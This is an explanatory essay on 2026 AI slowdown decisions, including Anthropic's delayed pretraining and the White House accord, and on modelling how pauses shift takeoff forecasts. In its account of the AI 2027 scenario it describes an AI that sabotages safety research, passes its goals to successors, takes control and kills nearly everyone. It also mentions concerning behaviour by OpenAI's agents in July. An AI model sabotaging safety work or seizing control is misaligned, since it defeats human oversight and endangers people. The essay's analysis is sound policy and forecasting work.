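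### The call to slow down

Seven months later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July had convinced him that a more capable group with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage.

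Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI might behave. Current models are much more useful for this research. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since it could not carry out the others alone.

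Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also supported giving evaluators employee-like access. But public endorsements are easy to make, and none of these statements set a date for stopping anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

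METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the company was speeding up when Amodei published his essay asking everyone to slow down. This finding can't show whether the essay had an effect, because the investigation ended on 29 October, less than seven weeks after the essay appeared, and most of the acceleration had come earlier. The investigation can't be counted as a result of the essay either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said that it began well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

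### Six weeks at Anthropic

The first sign of a real delay came in October, when Anthropic filed documents for its stock market listing. Amodei gave the details in a second essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the long initial stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no incident had caused it, and that the company wanted better protection against theft and better alignment before pretraining began.

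He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is only 6 to 12 percent of the year or two he had hoped to gain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up for part of the delay. But Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers could slow its progress for longer than the delay does.

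Anthropic also tried a new rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. The rule directly slows the feedback loop by adding time to each cycle. This delay could matter little now, when a generation takes months, but a great deal if generations became very short.

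Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company also decides which work counts as safety research. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, because it told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing makes the delay better documented than most corporate promises, and it means Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay.

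We can't tell whether the essay, the preparations for the listing or the security problem itself caused the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not regard the delay as expensive. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, and their buying may have raised the price.

An earlier decision at Anthropic may have had a larger effect. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months over rivals as a result. If so, rivals did fill the gap left by the delay, and the decision reduced Anthropic's lead more than it delayed public access to an AI of that quality. But Amodei was defending the company's record at the time, and nobody else has published an estimate.

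Rivals did not match the November delay. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. According to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of UA.News' article, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently. The proposal may lead to something, but so far it is only a statement, and it did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

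*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the *AI 2027* forecasters, argues that Anthropic's steps are far too small. It says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It calls for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. By the forecasters' standard, a single company's delay matters mainly if it helps to bring about an agreement.

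### The president and the accord

Such an agreement depends heavily on the US government. UA.News explains that if competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Companies can lawfully pause on their own, but the law may stop them from pausing together, which would set each of them back the least.

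On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI the same day. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

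The accord does not limit computing power, training or release dates, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Trump could instead have backed the kind of law Amodei later described, under which a regulator could block a dangerous release and require companies to wait before using a new model to build the next.

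After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If they keep these commitments, the accord will have changed how companies oversee their models. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so the president would be responsible for only part of that change.

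The president's refusal to accept binding limits could matter more than the accord. A president can prevent a legal slowdown much more easily than he can create one, because he needs the support of Congress to pass a law but can veto one unless two thirds of both houses override him. But we don't know whether Congress would have passed such a law under another president, or whether companies in other countries would have slowed down too.

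### Was the race itself an accident?

All these people made their decisions in a race that had already begun. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, induces others to race as well. Amodei accepts that a company at the front speeds up the field. If this is right, some of the most important decisions may have come years earlier, when a few people founded companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

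The founders of DeepMind met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference on superintelligence that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to start. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set it up the following year partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, partly in reaction to OpenAI.

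In the "quiet AGI" counterfactual, nobody organises around AGI early, so there is no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still develop neural networks, but they treat language models as ordinary business software for answering customers and negotiating with suppliers. The companies buy fewer chips, and by 2026 their largest models are only about as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI actually released in 2023.

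Then they notice that larger models work much better. Chips have improved in the meantime, which lets them scale up very quickly and roughly catch up with the events of *AI 2027* by 2028. Takeoff in this story comes only slightly later, but it is more abrupt. It is also more dangerous, because hardly anyone has spent the previous decade working on safety.

The story probably makes catching up too easy. In it, companies train a model the size of GPT-4 in 2026 for a few million dollars, whereas the real one cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, waiting three or four years reduces $100 million to between $25 million and $35 million. Better methods would have to provide the rest of the saving, and a smaller and less excited field would probably have found them later.

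Sceptics reply that the idea of AGI did not depend on Yudkowsky or DeepMind. Philosophy students were already reading about thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were using the falling cost of computing to predict when machines would match people. As computing got cheaper, somebody would have tried larger models and seen them improve. Some sceptics think that AI would now be only six months to a year behind where it is.

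People who doubt that individual decisions have changed the course of AI development have some evidence. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. That same year, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks fell predictably as the training data grew, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known work on scaling. The basic discovery about scaling looks like what the sociologist Robert Merton called a "multiple", a discovery that several people make independently.

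An earlier attempt to organise AI research also suggests that enthusiasm was not enough, since people believed in ambitious AI decades before the necessary chips existed. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s without reaching its goals. The institute concludes that progress depended on more computing power then, as it does now.

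But cheap computing does not determine how people use it. Google had the transformer and plenty of chips, yet OpenAI brought a chatbot to 100 million users. Without that success, Google might have kept its models for search and translation for several more years. People who defend this counterfactual also point to solar and nuclear power, which investors and governments neglected for long periods although the science was available. One participant in the debate attributes about half of the race towards autonomous AGI to culture and early choices. Others think replacing human labour is so profitable that companies would have pursued it in any culture. No one has a good way to test these guesses.

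The two sides disagree mainly about timing. They agree that without the early believers, other people would now be leading the field and paying less attention to safety. It is therefore more plausible that the founders influenced who controls AI and what its makers worry about than that they greatly affected whether it arrives.

The AI Now Institute warns that the idea of inevitability is useful to AI companies. If people believe that another company will build AGI whenever one declines to, governments have an excuse to do nothing. The claim may still be true, since the work at Google and Baidu is evidence that some steps were replaceable. But the companies' interest in it is a good reason to ask for such evidence whenever a company or government says it had no choice.

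### Dates, form and control

The decisions of 2026 affected different things, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Decision | Who decided | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI's leaders | Some training stopped, then resumed without internet access | Two weeks and 11 days |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's leaders | The release of one model | About two and a half to seven weeks |
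| Dropping the pause pledge | Anthropic's leaders | A written promise | Since February |
| Amodei's essay and the endorsements | The heads of the leading companies | Public positions, and outside evaluators at Anthropic | Since September |
| Delaying pretraining | Anthropic's leaders | The start of one large training run | At least six weeks |
| Refusing binding limits | The president | No change to the law | Still in force |

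OpenAI's pauses, the shelved release and Anthropic's delay each changed one company's dates by weeks. Holding back Mythos may have changed a date by months, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Nobody has measured whether these decisions changed when the whole field will reach a milestone.

The changes to form and control could last longer. OpenAI can train without internet access for years after an 11-day pause, and Anthropic's managers keep the discretion they gained in February until they give it up or a government takes it away. The founders of the AGI companies probably had a much larger effect of this kind, though we can judge it only by imagining how history would have gone without them.

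The rivals' endorsements, the accord and the president's refusal have not measurably changed the pace of AI development. Even a large effect from the refusal would be impossible to measure, because nobody had a schedule for a law that Congress never passed. A company that pauses, by contrast, can compare its actual release date with the planned one.

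## How far can one decision shift a stage forecast?

The companies that paused in 2026 moved their own dates by weeks. Whether a few weeks matter depends on when they fall, who keeps working during the pause, and whether we care about the date of superintelligence or about who builds it and how safely. Milestone forecasts consist of explicit numbers, so we can study these questions by changing one number at a time.

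### Pauses and slower research

In the simplified baseline, it takes 1.24 years to go from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and finally superintelligence. Four decisions would change that total as follows.

| Decision | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to superintelligence | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
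| Three-month pause in the first gap | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.49 |
| Three-month pause in the last gap | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| First multiplier cut from 5 to 3 | 1.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.77 |
| Last multiplier cut from 100 to 60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.32 |

A three-month pause delays later stages by three months whenever it happens. It lengthens the first gap between stages by less than a third but triples the last, from about six weeks to four and a half months. A late pause also holds back much more research, because three months of work equals 15 months of human-only research when the multiplier is 5 and 25 years when it is 100. If a company let its AI work on safety during the pause, a late pause could produce twenty times as much safety research as an early one, but the company would have to trust the AI whose safety it was trying to check.

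Slower research has a different effect. Suppose a government requires people to approve every large experiment, and this cuts the first multiplier from 5 to 3. The first gap then takes 16 months instead of just under 10. A company would have to pause for more than six months to cause the same delay. Cutting the multiplier from m to m′ over a gap of *G* human-only years adds

G · (1/m′ − 1/m)

years. A pause costs its own length once, whereas a slower pace costs something every month until somebody lifts the restriction. Restrictions therefore do most where a gap would have taken a long time anyway. Cutting the last multiplier by the same 40 percent adds only a month.

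A published forecast gives a similar result. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift to date the automated coder. He thought it would require an uplift of 20, up from 2 at the time, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which gives a date of May 2028. A three-month pause would move that to August 2028. If a limit on computing power stretched the doubling time to seven and a half months, the date would be about April 2029.

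Changes in acceleration can matter even more. Zvi Mowshowitz warns that even small ones can dramatically change when things happen. Under Chan and colleagues' rule, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the last, and nine doublings take 17 months. If each took 85 percent as long as the last, nine doublings would take 23 months, even with the first taking the same time as before.

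A short pause can also become a lasting restriction if it repeats for each new model, like the wait of up to 90 days that Amodei proposed. Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Without waiting, developers finish the fifth generation after 11.6 months. If they wait three months after each of the first four, they finish it after 23.6 months. Each further wait adds to the delay, and because each cycle now takes at least three months, Ord's theorem rules out infinite ability at any finite date.

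These calculations assume that developers resume where they stopped. In practice, chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas during a pause, so a company might progress unusually fast afterward and recover some of the lost time. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The change also lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. This is more realistic than subtracting three months from a schedule, but it still requires a guess about how much progress depends on computing power.

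### When rivals carry on

All these delays apply to the whole field only if everyone accepts them. If the leader pauses for *P* months, and a runner-up *L* months behind keeps to its own schedule, then

delay to the frontier = the smaller of P and L

If the leading company pauses alone, it can delay the first SAR by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the leader would build a SAR in December 2027 and the rival in February 2028. If the leader pauses for two months, the first SAR arrives two months later, and both companies build one at the same time. If the leader pauses for six months, the delay is still two months, but the rival builds the first SAR. If every company able to build a SAR pauses for six months, the delay is the full six months.

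The limit holds only if the rival's schedule stays the same. A rival that copies the leader's methods might slow down when it has nothing new to copy, and the delay could then exceed *L*. But a rival that wins the leader's customers might be able to buy more chips and catch up faster.

The leading American companies are now almost level by public measures. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese developers are further behind. In August, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put them about seven months behind on the Epoch index.

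If these figures were a good guide to who will build a SAR, a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic alone would hardly delay it. A pause by every American company would delay it by at most seven months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. A longer delay would require China's agreement or some way to slow Chinese developers.

But the figures compare released models, and companies keep their strongest systems to themselves for months. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Nobody has published a similar investigation of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese company, so the gap between their internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

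Test scores also leave out much of what a company needs to automate its research, such as enough computing power to run many copies of its AI. The AI Futures Project thinks 12 percent is still a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, but says it is unsure of the true figure. A Chinese company might match an American model's score but be unable to run as many copies of its own model.

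A seven-month lag means that the leader had the rival's present score seven months ago, but the rival could take less time to catch up. At the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Project was using in August, the gap is about nine points. A rival that improves twice as fast could reach the leader's present score in three and a half months, and one that stole the leader's work could do so sooner. In November, Lifland and colleagues warned that if a company trained a SAR in the near future, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and might even get the model itself. The American lead could then disappear immediately, along with most of the time that an American pause could gain.

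### Small delays and large leads

A decision can have almost no effect on when takeoff ends and still have a large effect on who is ahead. The hyperbolic equation from economic history shows why. With *b* set to 1, it becomes

dx/dt = x²

and its solution is x(t) = 1/(1/x₀ − t). Suppose one unit of time is ten years and *x* measures a company's AI ability. A company that starts at 1 reaches infinity after ten years. One that starts at 0.99 gets there 37 days later, a difference of about 1 percent.

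| Years since the start | Company that started at 1 | Company that started at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 50 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 90 |

The second company is always 37 days behind. For the first nine years, neither company improves much in 37 days, so hardly anyone would notice the gap. Near the end, ability doubles within weeks, so the same 37 days leaves the second company with half the leader's ability, and later with less than a tenth.

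Suppose that after 9.8 years, when its ability is 50 and its rival's is 33, the leader pauses for 73 days. When it resumes, it is still at 50, but the rival has reached 99. The pause delays the date when the frontier reaches infinity by 37 days, the longest delay the runner-up limit allows. A forecaster who had predicted the date would still count the forecast as a success, even though a different company would now be in front.

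The company would also have lost its lead if it had paused for 73 days nine years earlier, but the difference in ability would have been about 1 percent, and the company would have had years to catch up. No current test can reliably measure a difference that small. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict fairly well when a takeoff will happen without any idea who will lead it.

The value of a lead depends on how quickly a company can use it. If the company needs a year to turn better AI into factories or military power, a rival will reach similar strength long before it finishes, but if it could disable its rivals' computers within a week, it would need only a few days' lead. The equation also exaggerates the gap, because real ability cannot become infinite. If progress slows after a certain point, the second company reaches that point 37 days after the first and the two are level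 again.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario puts its main decision at a moment like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, describes it as roughly 80th percentile for speed, so about four in five of the futures its writers considered would move more slowly.

Lifland described the plot on AXRP. In early 2027, AI is close to automating all coding at the leading American company, OpenBrain. China steals OpenBrain's model and is then only a few months behind. During the year, staff find signs that the newest AI has goals of its own and may be sabotaging safety research. The company decides to carry on, so an employee resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

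In one ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, and officials gradually hand it more of the work of government and industry. It has effective control by 2030, when it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, though nobody has time to be sure of that beforehand.

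Both endings go through the same stages in the same order and reach superintelligence. The vote shifts the schedule by months but completely changes the outcome. This is not evidence that a real vote would have so large an effect, because the writers decided what would follow from each choice. They also thought the ending in which the race continues was more likely.

Lifland said the forecasters wrote two endings partly to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and they hoped that two would appeal to more people.

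He also said the writers had tried for some time to find an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe. They gave up because a longer slowdown required international politics that they found hard to believe. The runner-up limit applies here too, since the committee can use up OpenBrain's lead over China but cannot extend it. In the successful ending, humanity is luckier than the writers thought it could reasonably expect to be.

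A committee's decision also depends on several people. On a nine-member committee, if eight members are each equally likely to vote either way, the ninth has a 27 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. If each of the eight has a 70 percent chance of voting to continue, that figure falls to 14 percent. The employee who leaks the memo may have more influence than any committee member, because without the leak there would have been less pressure to reconsider.

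### The point of no return

In the ending where the race continues, people lose the power to change course well before they die. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* calls this the point of no return, the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day might come when a dangerous AI goes into use, when it finishes training, or years earlier. He expects us to lose influence gradually rather than in a single day.

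He argues that this point could come before economic growth speeds up, because taking power may require less than transforming an economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but could still advise a political faction. It might only need to persuade powerful people to ignore the few researchers who consider it unsafe. A government might also keep its best AI secret, in which case the economy would gain little from it.

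Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks other societies would already have found it very hard to reverse that dominance. World growth did not really take off until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it shows that power can shift long before growth does. It is less convincing about when the shift became irreversible, because we are judging that with hindsight.

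This point matters more than most milestones to anyone with a decision to make, because after it nobody can order a pause. Mowshowitz treats its date as a separate forecast and thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass it in 2027.

Nobody can directly observe the point after which a different decision could no longer prevent a takeoff. A company can check whether its AI has replaced its programmers, but it would have to try a different decision to find out whether one would still work. The point may also come at different times for different people. If rivals are only weeks behind, one company's managers might lose their chance to prevent a takeoff while governments acting together could still do so.

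### Does the order of arrival settle the outcome?

*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025) puts the decisive moment even earlier. It compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Williams expects a few companies or governments to control, with decentralised collective intelligence (DCI), in which many participants solve problems together without a central authority. Williams claims that whichever becomes dominant first will shape everything that follows, because feedback would make it practically impossible to switch later. Competition and concentrated power would become permanent if AGI came first, and cooperation would if DCI did.

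The argument relies on analogies with competing technologies, the concentration of wealth and cooperation among animals. It is still a hypothesis, which Williams proposes to test with simulations and historical cases. Lock-in of the kind Brian Arthur described also requires the two to compete, but they might not, since a large open community could use AI built by a few companies. Markets and science also solve problems without a central authority. If they count as DCI, it arrived centuries ago and did not prevent a race to build AGI. Otherwise, the claim needs a clear test of when DCI has arrived.

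The argument that order matters is stronger for two other developments, AI that can automate research and reliable methods for controlling that AI. An uncontrolled AI that designs its successors could pass on its own goals, as in *AI 2027*. Suppose developers need 18 months from the start of the baseline takeoff to find reliable methods, and keep working on them through any pause. Superintelligence then arrives about three months before the methods are ready. With a three-month pause, it still arrives four days before they are ready. If the first multiplier falls from 5 to 3, the methods are ready three months before they are needed, provided the restriction doesn't slow safety research too.

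A modest delay looks decisive here only because the example assumes the methods take exactly 18 months. If they were equally likely to take any length of time up to five years, they would be ready in time in 25 percent of cases without a delay, 30 percent with the pause and 35 percent with the slower multiplier. On these assumptions, a decision that delays the date by a few months improves the odds by 5 to 10 percentage points.

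### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Most takeoff forecasters leave such decisions out by making their forecasts conditional. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or AI companies. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that the supporting documents for its later forecasts had implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. The group decided to assume from then on that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, which it thought more informative than guessing how much people would slow things down.

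That is a sensible way to divide the work, because someone who knows a lot about AI research may know very little about Congress, and an official considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one. But the official also needs a forecast of what the slowdown would change. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how their dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

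*AI 2027* partly does this by telling the story twice, but without probabilities readers can't tell how much each choice matters. Suppose a committee has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, and the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

The committee members need the two separate figures, which differ by a factor of six, while someone deciding whether to buy insurance might need only the overall figure.

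To estimate the overall chance of a SAR by a given date, forecasters would also have to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a SAR has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. The overall chance is then 42 percent if a slowdown is 20 percent likely, and 26 percent if it is 60 percent likely. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore still disagree widely about when a SAR will arrive.

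At the end of 2026, the effect of a single decision may well be the most uncertain number in the calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has set out five things an AI law should include, but that the president has so far refused binding limits. Even a very detailed technical forecast may not help with a question that depends mostly on politics.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR a 90 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and another gives it 40 percent. If nobody slows down and a SAR arrives by then, they score 0.01 and 0.36. If governments impose a long pause in June 2027, neither forecast can be scored. Sarma and colleagues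 complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable. The conditional questions they recommend would make forecasts more useful to officials but leave even fewer to score.

If a pause breaks a forecast's assumption that nobody slows down, the period before the pause still provides some evidence about the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. If a pause began in January 2028 and no automated coder had arrived, Kokotajlo would have given slightly better than even odds to something that didn't happen. Lifland's forecast would have faced a much weaker test, because his median date was still two years away. The later the forecast date, the more likely it is that a slowdown will come first and leave the forecast untested.

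Forecasters also need to say what counts as a slowdown. Even OpenAI's 11-day pause might count under the strict August wording, because the company was not going as fast as it could. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed only that there would be "no substantial deliberate slowdown". People could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is substantial. If a SAR arrives in February 2028, a sympathetic judge might blame the delay and call the forecast right, while a critic would call it wrong. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by setting a threshold in advance, such as a delay of more than three months at any of the three leading companies.

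The forecast may help cause a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues predicted a SAR in 2027 and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause. If companies take their advice, there will probably be no SAR that year, and nobody will know whether the prediction would otherwise have come true.
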